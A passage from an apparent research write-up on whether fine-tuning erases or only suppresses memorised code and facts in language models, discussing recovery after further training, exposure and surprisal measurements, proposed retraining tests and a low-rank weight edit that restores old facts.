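where α measures how much the prompts have in common, and δ_b is the gradient of the penalty for new fact b with respect to its internal state. Nothing on the right depends on the particular old fact, so all the old facts shift together towards the new answers. Their differences from one another survive, which is why recall can return once the shift reverses. The slow decline comes from separate changes to each fact, and Palit and colleagues regard only that part as real loss.

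StarCoder2-7B's fall and partial recovery look much like the first two phases. The other two models could have gone through the same phases within the first epoch, before anyone tested them. But Palit and colleagues found no recovery when they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on real products, whose names hint at the manufacturer. The model remained unable to recall the old facts because the shift kept helping it with the new ones. Java files share many conventions that help a model predict them, which may be why StarCoder2's recall remained low.

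*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) reports that some complex sequences seen once in pre-training seemed to vanish and later reappeared, and that adding random noise to the weights could also bring such sequences back. The study excluded sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but looser copies could have remained. Two of its examples are an automatic reply from an Ubuntu help channel and a stock disclaimer from a blog, and variants of both could easily recur in the training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that memorised book passages that models no longer produced after alignment training returned after further training on other texts.

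Some memories do seem to disappear almost completely. Jagielski and colleagues tested for traces with a measure called exposure:

exposure = log2(number of possible strings) − log2(rank of the true string)

The rank is the true string's position when all possible strings are ordered from most to least likely under the model. In a speech-recognition model, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps after the strings were removed from the training data, and to about 2 after another 40,000. The true string went from the top 1 in 16,000 candidates to roughly the top quarter. Exposure is measured without generating text, so a slight change in the most likely token cannot explain the fall. In the language model, exposure returned to the level of guessing, but it had only reached about 2 before that.

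Fine-tuning probably erases some memorised code and suppresses the rest without erasing it. StarCoder2-7B recovered a quarter of the spans it had stopped reproducing, which is hard to explain if the first epoch had erased them all. The spans it did not recover could have been either erased or suppressed.

### How to tell them apart

Researchers could start by measuring the surprisal of each lost suffix in the fine-tuned model. Suppose a suffix has a surprisal of 2 bits in the original model, 10 bits after fine-tuning, and 60 bits in a model that never trained on it. The fine-tuned model would reproduce it by plain sampling only about once in a thousand attempts, yet it would retain 50 bits of the 58-bit reduction in surprisal that came from training. A surprisal near 60 bits would suggest erasure but not prove it, because a shift like the one Palit and colleagues describe could raise the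 surprisal of code that is still stored.

Retraining the model on a random half of the lost snippets would be a more decisive test. If one common shift hides them all, brief retraining on that half should also bring back much of the other half. If fine-tuning erased them one by one, only the retrained half should return. The test would need to exclude snippets that share text across the two halves. It would also need to be repeated on similar code that the model had never trained on, to measure how much of the improvement comes from better prediction of such code rather than recovered memory.

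It is also possible to edit the weights directly. Palit and colleagues took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, ΔW, and removed its largest component:

edited weights = fine-tuned weights − σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ

Here u_1 and v_1 are the pair of directions along which ΔW is strongest, and σ_1 is its strength along them. In OLMo 2 1B, removing this component restored most of the old facts, including those that had not recovered by themselves, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The model also lost some of the new facts, so a fair comparison is with an unedited checkpoint that knows equally many of them.

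Researchers could try the same edit on the StarCoder2 checkpoints that Salerno and colleagues saved. The 7-billion-parameter model after its first epoch is the best place to start, because at least 95 of the spans it had stopped reproducing reappeared in its output after further training.
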